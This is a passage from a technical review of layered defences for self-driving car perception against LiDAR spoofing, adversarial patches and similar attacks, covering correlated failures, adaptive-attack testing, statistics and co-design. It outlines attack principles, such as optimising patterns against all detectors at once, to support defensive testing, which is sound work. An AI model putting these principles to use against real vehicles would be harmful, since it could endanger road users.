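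ISO/SAE 21434, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Neither they nor Regulation 155 sets a minimum number of false LiDAR points a car must withstand or a maximum time for its fallback to take effect. Two manufacturers can therefore meet all the requirements with cars that respond very differently to the same laser attack.

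## Testing whether the layers work together

No regulation or standard sets a pass mark for resisting a laser attack, so manufacturers have to find out for themselves whether their layers of defence work together. The cheapest method is to test each layer separately and multiply the miss rates. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks would then have a combined miss rate of 0.1%, but the true figure may be 50 times higher.

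### Why miss rates cannot be multiplied

Let M₁, M₂ and M₃ be the events that layers 1, 2 and 3 miss an attack. The chance that all three miss it is

P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × P(M₃ | M₁ and M₂),

where P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance that layer 2 misses an attack that layer 1 has already missed. If the layers fail independently, earlier misses make no difference. Each factor is then 0.1, and the product is 0.1³, or 0.1%.

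Now suppose that one attack in twenty defeats all three layers, perhaps because all three depend on the same clock. Each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall. The common cause accounts for half of those misses, so among the other 95% of attacks each layer misses 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. If these remaining misses are independent, the share that gets past all three layers is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501,

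or about 5%. For 1,000 attacks, the two cases look like this.

| Attacks that get past | Independent layers | One attack in 20 defeats every layer |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Layers 1 and 2 | 10 | 53 |
| Layers 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 50 |
| A fourth layer with the same weakness | 0.1 | 50 |

Testing each layer separately can't distinguish the two cases, because every layer misses 10% of attacks in both. The difference appears only when developers test layer 2 on the attacks that layer 1 missed. In the right-hand column, layer 2 stops 90% of all attacks but only 47% of the ones layer 1 missed.

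Designers have long relied on sensors failing independently. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) assumes that the errors of different sensors are approximately independent. It argues that fog affects cameras and LiDARs differently, since a camera may miss an object while a LiDAR may report one that isn't there. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives a counterexample in which radar and LiDAR software both sometimes have trouble separating a stationary object from the background, so both may miss the same one. Attackers are harder to defend against than fog because they look for shared weaknesses. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says extra sensors protect against random attacks, but not against someone who knows the sensor and targets it.

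Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured how far neural networks depart from independence. They trained networks on small image collections and varied the training data, the architecture and the starting weights. Even the most diverse networks made errors with a correlation of about 0.60. If two layers each miss a share p of attacks and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss

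p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p at 0.1 and ρ at 0.6, the probability that both layers fail is 6.4%, instead of the 1% expected if they failed independently. The common-cause example above is not an extreme case, since its correlation is only 0.47.

Special training brought the average correlation between the networks' errors down to zero, but made the individual networks less accurate. Giving the networks different views of the same 3D digits reduced the correlation more efficiently, though not enough to make it safe to multiply their error rates. These were ordinary errors on simple images, and all the networks did the same job. A camera detector and a check on LiDAR shadows may have less in common, but a developer would have to measure that.

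### A table of attacks against layers

A test of the whole stack can start with a table of what each layer should do against each attack. Zhang and colleagues provide a template in their review, which lists the attacks each group of defences targets and how the defences limit the resulting error. For example, hardware defences reduce the strength, precision or continuity of the false signal, while fusion adds a condition the error must meet. The table below does the same for five attacks from earlier sections, leaving out the fallback, which applies to all of them.

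| Attack | Sensor protection | Model | Anomaly detector | Other sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser creates a phantom car | Random pulses help | Accepts many phantoms | Shadow check helps at short range | Camera may contradict the LiDAR |
| Laser hides a pedestrian | Attackers can bypass fingerprinting | Cannot restore lost points | Noise pattern may reveal the attack | Camera may still detect the person |
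| Mirror creates a phantom | No effect | No effect | Brightness check helps | Thermal camera helps, ordinary camera may not |
| Adversarial patch changes a car's label | No effect | Retraining helps against similar patches | Size and behaviour checks help | LiDAR still measures the shape |
| Attacker delays one sensor's frames | Signed timestamps may help | No effect | Most physics checks miss it | Fusion is the target |

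Each cell is a claim to test. The rows also show where there are few defences. For example, a car without a thermal camera relies mainly on one brightness check to defend against mirrors.

### Removing one layer at a time

The next test, called ablation, measures what each layer contributes. Developers run the same attacks against the full stack and then against the stack with one layer switched off, repeating this for every layer. With six layers, this takes seven set-ups, whereas testing every combination would take 64.

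A layer can be useful even if removing it barely changes the miss rate, because the other layers cover nearly the same attacks. If the three layers in the example above are independent, removing one raises the miss rate from 0.1% to 1%. With the common cause, removing one raises it only from 5.0% to 5.3%, although removing all three would let every attack through. Developers should therefore also test each layer alone and switch off pairs they suspect of overlapping.

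Ganiuly and colleagues tested their three braking safeguards separately and then together. The combined safeguards cut collisions by 68.9% across all scenarios. They cut false emergency braking by 54.1%, less than the 63.7% achieved by the three-frame rule alone. The other two safeguards may have undone part of that rule's benefit, or the two figures may cover different sets of runs. Switching off one safeguard at a time would have helped show which explanation is right.

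When it tests a safeguard alone, the study also reports results only for the problem that safeguard was meant to solve. It gives a figure for the three-frame rule on phantoms but none on real obstacles, where waiting for three frames could delay braking. An ablation should therefore record every outcome for every set-up.

### Attacks optimised against the whole stack

A defence that stops existing attacks may fail against an attack designed to defeat it. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated ten published detectors of adversarial images by tailoring their attacks to them. Warren He and colleagues showed the same year that combining weak defences did not produce a strong one, because an attacker could optimise against all of them together. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defences for image classifiers. Seven of them worked mainly by hiding the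 gradient, which attackers use to find the small input changes that do the most harm. Better attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

To test a perception stack in the same way, developers can look for the pattern δ that minimises

G(δ) + Σₖ λₖ max(0, sₖ(δ) − τₖ).

G is small when the attack reaches its goal, sₖ is the suspicion score from check k, τₖ is that check's alarm threshold and λₖ is its weight. A check adds nothing to the sum while its score stays below the threshold, so the search can raise every score up to its threshold without penalty. The attack's goal should be to cause a collision or a needless stop while the tracker, planner and fallback are running.

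*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences using 94 types of patch, most of them meant to hide people. The results varied widely against attackers who knew the defence. SAC, which outlines and removes patches, was easy to bypass. LGS smooths areas where brightness changes abruptly, so attackers got around it by making smoother patches.

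PAD, which uses a large image-segmentation model, remained largely effective, and DIFFender, which includes random steps, held up better than a similar method. The researchers explain that both defences make it hard to optimise a patch. This is the warning sign from 2018, because such defences may still have the underlying weakness. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image.

Two other defences, Zmask and Jedi, are better in principle because they look for properties that a patch needs to work. An attacker who suppresses those properties also weakens the patch. But both defences gave below-average protection even against attackers who did not try to evade them. Certified defences have proofs that already cover adaptive attackers, but this guarantee lowered their scores in ordinary tests. With one patch on the YOLOv3 detector, the better certified method scored 69 out of 100, and the best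 uncertified method scored 87.

Many new detectors have not yet been tested against adaptive attackers. *AD²* assumes that attackers do not know about its detector, on the grounds that adapting would take very precise sound or electromagnetic patterns. That may be a real obstacle, but the paper does not measure it.

Developers also need to check that their adaptive attack is strong enough to test the defence. An attacker who knows the stack can still use methods that need no inside knowledge, so knowing more can't weaken their best attack. If a transferred attack succeeds more often than the adaptive one, the adaptive search has failed, and its low success rate isn't evidence that the defence works.

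### Unfamiliar attacks and undisturbed driving

Adaptive tests estimate the worst case. The stack also needs tests with attacks transferred from surrogate models that developers left out of training. Published transfer rates are a poor guide to how a particular product will respond, as the tests on commercial cars showed. Results can differ even between two trained versions of one design. Wang and colleagues printed a stop sign pattern supplied by its original designers and tested it on another trained version of the same kind of detector. The pattern worked in 47% of frames between 40 and 45 metres and never at closer range.

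Defences also generalise unevenly. Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences on a large set of patches, then tested them on patches from methods not included in the set. Against one of these methods, SAC's score rose from 4 to 71, but Adyolo's rose only from 18 to 22, even though both had improved on familiar patches.

The stack also has to drive normally when nobody is attacking it. Running the same routes with the layers on and off shows how many false alarms, needless stops, missed objects and seconds of delay they add. A defence can cause the errors it is meant to prevent. PAD did well on digitally altered images, but in photographs of real scenes it tended to mistake people for adversarial patches, which led to detection errors.

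Tests of undisturbed driving should include ordinary faults such as dirty lenses and misaligned sensors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source toolkit with 41 fault routines for cameras, 27 for LiDAR and 26 for radar. Each routine has four severity levels, and the toolkit labels every altered frame with the fault type. Its categories include combined faults, so developers can use it to look for common causes without designing an attack. The paper illustrates the faults on recorded drives but does not measure how they affect detectors or fallbacks.

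### Measures from signal to collision

An attack success rate can refer to any stage of the pipeline, so a test report should give one figure for each.

| Level | Attack that hides a pedestrian | Attack that creates a phantom |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Share of real points lost | Number and accuracy of false points |
| Detection | Share of frames without a correct box while the car can still stop | Share of frames with a false box close enough to matter |
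| Track | Runs with no track when the car reaches its braking distance | Runs in which the tracker confirms the phantom |
| Trajectory | Smallest gap between car and pedestrian | Hardest braking and largest swerve |
| Outcome | Collisions | Needless stops and the crashes they cause |

Two measures apply to the whole stack, the number of false alarms per hour of undisturbed driving and the delay between the start of an attack and a safe response. Developers must measure this delay from end to end because the delays of successive layers add up. ADoPT's 2.1-second delay, for example, would use up all the time the car in the earlier pedestrian example had before it needed to brake.

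A layer's score on its own task may not reflect how well it protects the system. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet, which was only average at locating them, protected the detectors best. Averages also hide weak spots that an attacker can target. Zmask scored 57 on average but only 6 in its worst case, while NutNet averaged 77 and never fell below 56.

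How testers sample the frames matters too. An object of height L at distance D appears s = fL/D pixels high, where f is the focal length in pixels. If the car drives at speed v and the camera records η frames per second, Wang and colleagues show that the number of frames for each pixel of height is

ηLf/(vs²).

A sign therefore appears in four times as many frames at a height of about 30 pixels as at about 60. Earlier attacks sampled all sizes equally, which gave close-up views far more weight than they have on a real drive.

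### When detector errors become missed stops

Wang and colleagues turned harmless attacks on stop sign detectors into dangerous ones by correcting that sampling and concentrating on the distances at which the car can detect the sign and still stop. The table shows both changes for an attack on the YOLOv5 detector, with the simulated car driving at 35 miles per hour.

| Version of the attack | Sign missed, all distances | Sign missed, critical distances | Runs past the stop line |
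|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.0% | 26.6% | 0 of 10 |
| Realistic mix of sign sizes | 42.0% | 29.8% | 3 of 10 |
| Critical distances only | 46.3% | 35.9% | 4 of 10 |
| Both changes | 62.3% | 57.4% | 10 of 10 |

The overall miss rate rose by about half, while violations rose from 0% to 100% of runs. The outcome also depended on how hard the car braked. With Apollo's tracker settings, the original attack caused violations in 20% of runs when the car braked at 3.4 metres per second squared, and in none when it braked at 6. The same printed sign can therefore cause violations in one car but not in another with the same detector.

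The simulation may have made the original attacks look weaker than they are, because it dropped detections at random, independently in each frame, at the rates measured on the road. A tracker that deletes an object after six missed frames in a row is hard to defeat this way. With a miss rate of 60%, the chance that any given six frames are all misses is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. Real misses tend to cluster because the angle and light hardly change between frames, so long gaps are probably more common on the road than in the simulation. Replaying the recorded sequence of detections and misses would preserve the clusters.

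Few studies follow an attack through to its physical consequence. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, published in a journal in June 2026, narrowed 9,748 search results to 21 papers that attack a learned model in a running vehicle system and report what the vehicle did. Eighteen concern cars and three concern drones. Thirteen attack perception, seven attack end-to-end models and one attacks prediction and planning. None attacks the learned parts of localisation or control. Only four present attacks that need no inside knowledge of the model, and only one reports crashes into pedestrians.

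The selection leaves out attacks that disable a sensor without targeting a learned model, and the search ended in January 2024, so much of the LiDAR spoofing described earlier is missing. The taxonomy's most useful finding for testers is a lack of research on why some attacks on models never lead to a system-level failure. Whole-stack tests could help fill this gap if developers logged the stage at which each failed attack stopped. The logs would show which conditions in the System Error Propagation Graph real attacks fail to meet.

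### Datasets, simulators, hardware and roads

Most of the 21 studies used simulators, which are cheaper and safer than road tests. Simulators also let researchers change the surroundings freely and record everything that happens inside the system. However, each test environment leaves something out.

| Environment | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded dataset | Detection and false-alarm rates on real scenes | What happens after the car brakes or steers |
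| Simulation | Collisions and needless stops over many repeatable runs | Whether real sensors respond as the model assumes |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Delays, overload and the switch to a fallback on the vehicle's own computer | Whether an attacker could produce the signal outdoors |
| Test track | The whole chain under a physical attack | Rare failures, because runs are few and expensive |
| Public road without attacks | False alarms in real traffic and weather | The response to an attack |

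In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the real vehicle computer, and sometimes real sensors, to a simulated road. Such a test would reveal a defence that is accurate but too slow. Khan and colleagues recommend these tests and test-track studies because most of the attacks they reviewed had been demonstrated only digitally or in simulation.

The environments are most useful in combination. Wang and colleagues combined road footage with simulation to get realistic detector errors without risking a crash. A developer could also run the same few scenarios in simulation, on the vehicle's hardware and on a track. If the simulated results match those from the track, the simulator's thousands of other runs become more credible. There is still no agreed set of common scenarios. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, propose standard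 datasets, measures and test procedures as a direction for future research.

### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose a stack stops every attack in N independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible at 95% confidence, which Gottschalk and colleagues show is about

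p = 3/N.

A stack that passes 300 trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 1%, because a stack that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of passing all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰).

Smaller samples leave much more uncertainty about the true violation rate. No violations in ten runs, as in each of the original stop sign tests, is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. The trials must also be independent, and 300 frames from one approach to one sign are closer to one trial than to 300.

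Very low failure rates are impractical to prove directly. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) cites a calculation by the research organisation RAND that it would take about 5 billion miles of driving to show a death rate 20% below that of human drivers. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that directly proving perception safe would require at least 1.5 trillion labelled images and cost more than a trillion euros.

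Multiplying the layers' miss rates is attractive because it requires far fewer trials than testing the whole stack. Showing directly that a stack misses no more than 0.1% of attacks takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If its three layers were independent, it would be enough to show that each misses no more than 10%, which takes about 40 trials without a failure per layer, or 120 in all. Checking the whole stack for a large common cause of failure also takes few trials. If one attack in twenty defeats every layer, 60 randomly chosen attacks on the stack have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure.

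The 3/N limit applies only to the kinds of attack in the test. If all 300 trials use lasers that flood a LiDAR continuously, they put no limit on the failure rate against a laser that fires only while the LiDAR scans the pedestrian. The limit also doesn't apply to an adaptive search, which looks for the worst case instead of sampling typical ones. If the search finds even one successful attack, that proves the stack has a weakness, but a failed search may only mean that the attacker needed more time.

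## Designing the layers together

Before testing a finished system for weaknesses, the manufacturer has to decide which layers to build, where to put them and how strict to make each one. Co-design means making these decisions together, because each affects the others. For example, a stricter anomaly detector may catch more phantoms but take longer, so the car may need a longer-range sensor to stop in time.

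### Co-design as an optimisation problem

Let x be a complete design, including the strength and placement of every layer. The designer looks for the x with the least expected harm,

H(x) = Σₐ pₐ Σₒ P(o | a, x) cₒ,

while keeping delay T, false alarms F, computing load G and cost K below fixed limits. Here a is a situation, such as a laser attack or ordinary driving, and o is an outcome, such as a collision or a needless stop.

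| Term | Meaning | How well designers can estimate it today |
|---|---|---|
| pₐ | How often situation a occurs | Poorly for attacks, because attackers choose what works |
| P(o \| a, x) | Chance that situation a leads to outcome o with design x | Partly, for known attacks, by simulation and track tests |
| cₒ | Harm done by outcome o | Partly, but comparing a blocked road with an injury takes judgement |
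| T | Time from signal to braking | Well, on the vehicle's own computer |
| F | False alarms per hour | Well, though rare ones take a lot of driving to measure |
| G and K | Computing load; price, power and weight | Well |

Engineers can already solve the design problem when there is no attacker. In *CODEI*, Milojevic, Zardini and colleagues (2025) chose a self-driving car's body, sensors, detection software, planner and computer together. They simulated urban driving to find where the planner needs to know whether there is an object. They then used real recordings to estimate how often each combination of sensor and detector misses objects or reports false ones. A solver took 75 seconds to pick the best set for given priorities from 667 possible sensor installations. Cameras suited cheap, light designs, while LiDARs suited designs that needed little power and computing. Every design for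 the most demanding task included a LiDAR.

*CODEI* does not account for attackers. It treats a place as covered if at least one sensor covers it, so its solver does not favour overlapping coverage. The lowest-power designs had only one or two LiDARs and no cameras, so one kind of laser attack could affect every sensor. Wherever a missed pedestrian would be too close to avoid, a designer could require coverage by three sensors that do not fail together, instead of by one sensor. Running the solver with this requirement would then show how many extra resources the protection needs.

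Designers can also give more weight to dangerous errors than to harmless ones. In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) did this when training a camera system that helps aircraft avoid each other. Their system reduced collision risk by 37% compared with a baseline.

In *Synergistic Security for the Industrial Internet of Things*, Laszka, Abbas and colleagues (2018) included an attacker in their model. They divided a fixed budget between redundancy (more components), diversity (different types of component) and hardening (making each type harder to compromise). They proved that finding the best division is NP-hard, so no known method always does it quickly as the number of options grows. A search that makes random changes to a design still found good solutions in about a thousand steps, taking less than a second on a laptop. In a model of a Kentucky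 water network, combining the three approaches gave a much lower risk than spending the same money on one.

The cost figures show why diversity did well. Reducing the chance of an exploitable flaw in one component type to 6.25% costs 144 units. Two types, each with a 25% chance of a flaw, cost 33 units in total. If a stealthy attacker has to compromise both, the chance of success is also 6.25% (0.25²). But the model assumes that flaws in different types are independent, and the cheaper design loses much of its advantage if both types share a flaw.

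The least certain figure is pₐ, because attackers respond to the design. It is therefore safer to minimise the harm from the worst plausible attack than the average harm from past ones. For example, suppose 90% of known attacks use lasers and the rest use adversarial patches. Design A stops 99% of laser attacks and 20% of patch attacks, while design B stops 80% of both. Against this mix, A lets through about 9% of attacks and B lets through 20%. If attackers switch entirely to patches, A lets through 80% and B still lets through 20%.

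*Bayesian and Multi-Objective Decision Support for Incident Mitigation in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes another way to deal with uncertainty, which is to run an optimisation many times and rank security measures by how often they appear in the solutions. A carmaker could use a different guess for pₐ in each run and prioritise the layers that appear in most of the solutions.

### What a delay costs in metres

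A car's stopping distance is

vt + v²/(2a),

where v is its speed, t the total delay before braking and a the deceleration. At 15 metres per second (34 miles per hour) and 6 metres per second squared, braking takes 18.75 metres. A base delay of 0.3 seconds for sensing, detection and planning adds 4.5 metres, for a total of 23.25. If the car also waits for three more frames at ten frames per second to confirm the object, it travels another 4.5 metres and needs 27.75 in all.

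If a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead, the car without the check stops in time, but the car with it hits the pedestrian at 5.7 metres per second (13 miles per hour).

The car could instead brake gently during the check, then brake fully if the check confirms the object or release the brakes if it does not. Compared with braking fully at once, this adds

(1 − g/a)(vτ − ½gτ²)

to the stopping distance, where g is the gentle deceleration and τ the length of the check.

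| Action during the 0.3-second check | Stopping distance | Speed on reaching a pedestrian 25 m ahead | Speed lost if the object is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep driving at full speed | 27.75 m | 5.7 m/s | 0 |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 26.2 m | 3.8 m/s | 0.6 m/s |
| Brake at 4 m/s² | 24.7 m | Stops in time | 1.2 m/s |
| Brake fully at 6 m/s² | 23.25 m | Stops in time | 1.8 m/s |

Braking gently during the check is better than waiting for it to finish. Even the gentlest braking recovers a third of the distance lost to the check, and a false alarm slows the car by little more than one mile per hour. The calculation assumes that the brakes respond instantly, but real brakes take a moment to build up force, which is another reason to start early. An attacker could still slow traffic with repeated phantoms, but would find it harder to cause a sudden stop.

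Driving slightly slower also helps. At 14.1 metres per second, two miles per hour slower, the car can wait for the full check and still stop within 25 metres.

A car moving at 15 metres per second travels 1.5 metres every tenth of a second. The prototype that rejects bad camera exposures takes about 109 milliseconds, or 1.6 metres of travel, and the camera cannot finish its picture until the check is complete. PhySense, which checks an object's label against its size and behaviour, takes 37 milliseconds, or about half a metre. If the car waited for a result from even the faster version of ADoPT, which looks for LiDAR points with no match in earlier scans, it would travel 10.5 metres. These times were measured on different computers, so a manufacturer would have to measure them again on its own hardware.

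Delays add up only when one step has to wait for another. Two checks running in parallel delay the car by no more than the slower one takes, provided the computer can run both at full speed. A slow check such as ADoPT should therefore run in parallel with the main path from sensor to brakes, so that it can end a response that has already begun without delaying the start of braking.

### Passing evidence to later layers

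Later checks work better if sensors pass on more of what they measure. PULSAR-Net, for example, needs full LiDAR waveforms. Yoshida and colleagues say most LiDARs discard these to save storage, bandwidth and time. Nagata and colleagues note that an earlier spoofing detection method faces the same obstacle. Cameras have the same problem, so Domeke and colleagues had to test exposure rejection on simulated exposures. Carmakers would have to request these data when ordering sensors, because software cannot recover them later.

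Passing on full waveforms would take about 50 times as much space as passing on ordinary LiDAR points. Sending the three highest peaks in each direction instead of one would take less space than full waveforms. This would preserve the real echo if at most two false pulses in that direction were stronger, but a rapid series of pulses could still include enough stronger ones to exclude it.

Timestamps take up much less space and can make a weak sensor defence more useful. On one LiDAR tested by Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, random pulse timing typically moved false points by only 1.5 metres, too little to break up a phantom car. But if the LiDAR also reports exactly when it fired, a later check can look for a pattern in those shifts.

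Suppose an attacker times false pulses to make a LiDAR detect a phantom object 30 metres away. The attacker expects the LiDAR to fire on schedule, but its timing varies.

| LiDAR fires | Phantom appears at | Real car appears at |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nanoseconds early | 31.5 m | 30 m |
| On schedule | 30 m | 30 m |
| 10 nanoseconds late | 28.5 m | 30 m |

The phantom moves with the firing time, while the real car stays where it is. Without the firing times, the phantom looks like a slightly blurred object. A check based on firing times would fail against an attacker who detects each pulse and responds after a fixed delay, but such an attacker can only create phantoms farther away than the attacking equipment.

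*NoiSense* (2017) applies a similar idea to industrial sensors. The defender disturbs a sensor at a random moment, which should change the noise in its readings. An attacker replacing those readings with false ones needs about a minute to notice the change, and until then the false readings have the wrong noise. A car cannot wait that long, but the method shows how a random action at the sensor can expose false data further along the pipeline.

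### When one layer undermines another

Smoothing can erase the traces of an attack that a later detector needs. If a filter averages each reading with the two before it, a false jump of 3 metres in one frame becomes an error of 1 metre spread over three frames. A detector with a 2-metre threshold would miss it. Smoothing would also weaken the noise pattern that *NoiSense* relies on.

Cleaning up a LiDAR scan can be dangerous because it can remove evidence of an attack. When a flooding attack hides a pedestrian, it leaves scattered points that can reveal the attack. A filter that deletes isolated points may remove them before the attack detector checks the scan, so the detector should receive an unfiltered copy.

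A detector can also examine the wrong version of an image. A check placed before resizing may miss the image-scaling attacks described earlier, so the detector should examine the image the model will receive. *Decamouflage* (2020) points out that these attacks do not depend on the model, so hardening the model does not stop them.

Domeke and colleagues warn that randomly varying a camera's exposure times may also disrupt systems designed for regular timing. A shift of 5 milliseconds corresponds to 7.5 centimetres of travel at 15 metres per second. Fusion software can correct for this if the camera reports the actual exposure time. If the software relies on a regular schedule instead, the defence itself causes a small misalignment between the sensors.

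Defences that act at different stages can still conflict. In *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) tested the rule that defences for machine-learning models can be safely combined if they act at different stages. In one of their examples, later adversarial training can suppress a hidden pattern that proves who owns a model. Across 30 new combinations, the rule predicted whether two defences would work together with a balanced accuracy of 36%, where guessing would score 50%.

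The study's own method scored 86%. It checks whether the later defence removes something the earlier one depends on, and whether it overwrites the earlier one's changes. The study covered privacy, fairness and ownership as well as attacks on classifiers, but not sensors, so the percentages may not apply to a car. Both checks do apply, and engineers can make them for every pair of layers (15 pairs for six layers) before building anything.

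### Integrated designs so far

*A Systematic Approach Toward Robust Perception in (Semi-)Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), published in IEEE's magazine *Computer*, proposes three stages for building a robust perception pipeline. It sorts attacks into broad categories and matches them with defences, which helps designers find gaps. The experiments used an open-source automotive perception module and large real-world datasets. Like other tests on recorded data, they cannot show whether a car with these defences would brake in time.

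*Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, a book chapter from April 2026, proposes a broader design. It combines backup modules, different types of sensors and algorithms, and regular changes to software and communication channels to make the system harder to predict. A cross-layer coordinator monitors alarms and reconfigures the system. The researchers tested two parts of this design separately on a small-scale car.

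In the first test, a laser blinded the car's depth camera, and a classifier was trained to detect the attack. On one part of the data, at the recommended threshold, the classifier wrongly flagged 3.98% of normal samples and missed no attacks. Across the whole dataset, the same type of classifier missed about 11% of attack samples, and its reported precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 22% of normal ones. The figures for the whole dataset are probably the better guide.

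In the second test, the researchers altered the detection model or its settings while the car was driving. The car's computer regularly calculated a hash, a short code that changes if a file changes, and compared it with a trusted value. The computer detected every alteration and switched to a backup module. In a demonstration, the car still stopped at a stop sign.

The interval between these checks matters more at road speed, because a car moving at 15 metres per second travels 75 metres in 5 seconds, the longest interval the researchers tried. They say that constantly checking every file may be impractical in a full-size vehicle, and suggest checking only safety-critical files or checking when a program restarts or is updated. They did not test the regular changes to software and channels, or an attack on both the camera and the software.

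Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) used a full-size Volkswagen ID.3 in *Connected Dependability Cage*. One monitor in their design compares the results of several AI models and excludes any that disagree with the majority. It checks only objects inside a zone that grows with the car's speed, which reduces computation and avoids alarms about distant objects. Other designs could benefit from doing the same. A second monitor looks for scenes unlike the training data and can switch the car to a simpler detector, which groups LiDAR points and fits basic shapes to them.

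In a car park, the researchers placed a box with a picture of a car on it in the road. The camera model detected a truck and the LiDAR model detected no vehicle. With only two models there was no majority to follow, so the monitor triggered an emergency stop. Stopping was sensible because a real box was in the way, but a picture beside the road would have been a harder test.

In the other test, a person lay in the car's path. The second monitor flagged the scene and the car stopped. After the researchers retrained the model on the recording, it recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. Learning from alarms is useful, but attackers could exploit it by showing the car the same strange pattern until automatic retraining makes the pattern seem normal. A person should therefore review the recordings before the model is retrained on them.

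Aslam and colleagues tested each monitor separately but did not measure error rates or test the switch to the simpler detector. That detector uses only LiDAR, so an attacker could use an odd picture to make the car stop relying on its cameras, then create false LiDAR points. The fallback should use at least one sensor that the same attacker is unlikely to control.

### How many layers are worth having

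The strongest objection to a layered design is that every layer can fail or be attacked. Each layer also costs money, uses computing time, and can cause accidents through false alarms. A coordinator is a particular risk because it can affect the whole car, and according to the April 2026 chapter, its faults can cascade through the entire system. One precaution is to let the coordinator slow the car or give a sensor less weight, but not to let it disable the emergency brake.

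Each extra layer also adds less benefit than the one before. Suppose a fleet faces 1,000 attacks a year, and one in ten successful attacks causes a crash. If each layer independently stops 90% of the attacks that reach it, the first prevents 90 crashes a year, the second nine and the third 0.9. If each layer's faults and false alarms cause two crashes a year, the third causes more crashes than it prevents. Shared weaknesses would change these figures, as in the common-cause example.

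A layer that covers a different weakness can be worth more than a more accurate one. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 attacks use mirrors, which neither of the first two layers can detect. A third layer that stops only half of them prevents 2.5 crashes, more than the two it causes.

The right number of layers also depends on the machine. During a 0.3-second check, a delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels less than half a metre, while a car at 70 miles per hour travels more than nine metres. Feng and colleagues recommend safeguards that suit each platform and its risks. They also criticise the industry for concentrating on accuracy and cost and often adding security as an afterthought. Adding security late is especially hard for perception systems, because a carmaker that has already bought its sensors may have no access to their raw data.

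A few dissimilar layers are therefore a better starting point than every available defence. For a city car, a reasonable set would be:

- a LiDAR with unpredictable pulses that also reports its firing times
- a fast check of whether LiDAR points behave like echoes from a real object
- a radar with its own computer and a direct route to the brakes
- a fallback that slows the car when its sensors disagree

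The radar is probably a better addition than a second camera network, because even the most diverse networks that Gottschalk and colleagues tested often made the same mistakes. The second network may still detect more pedestrians than the radar in ordinary driving.
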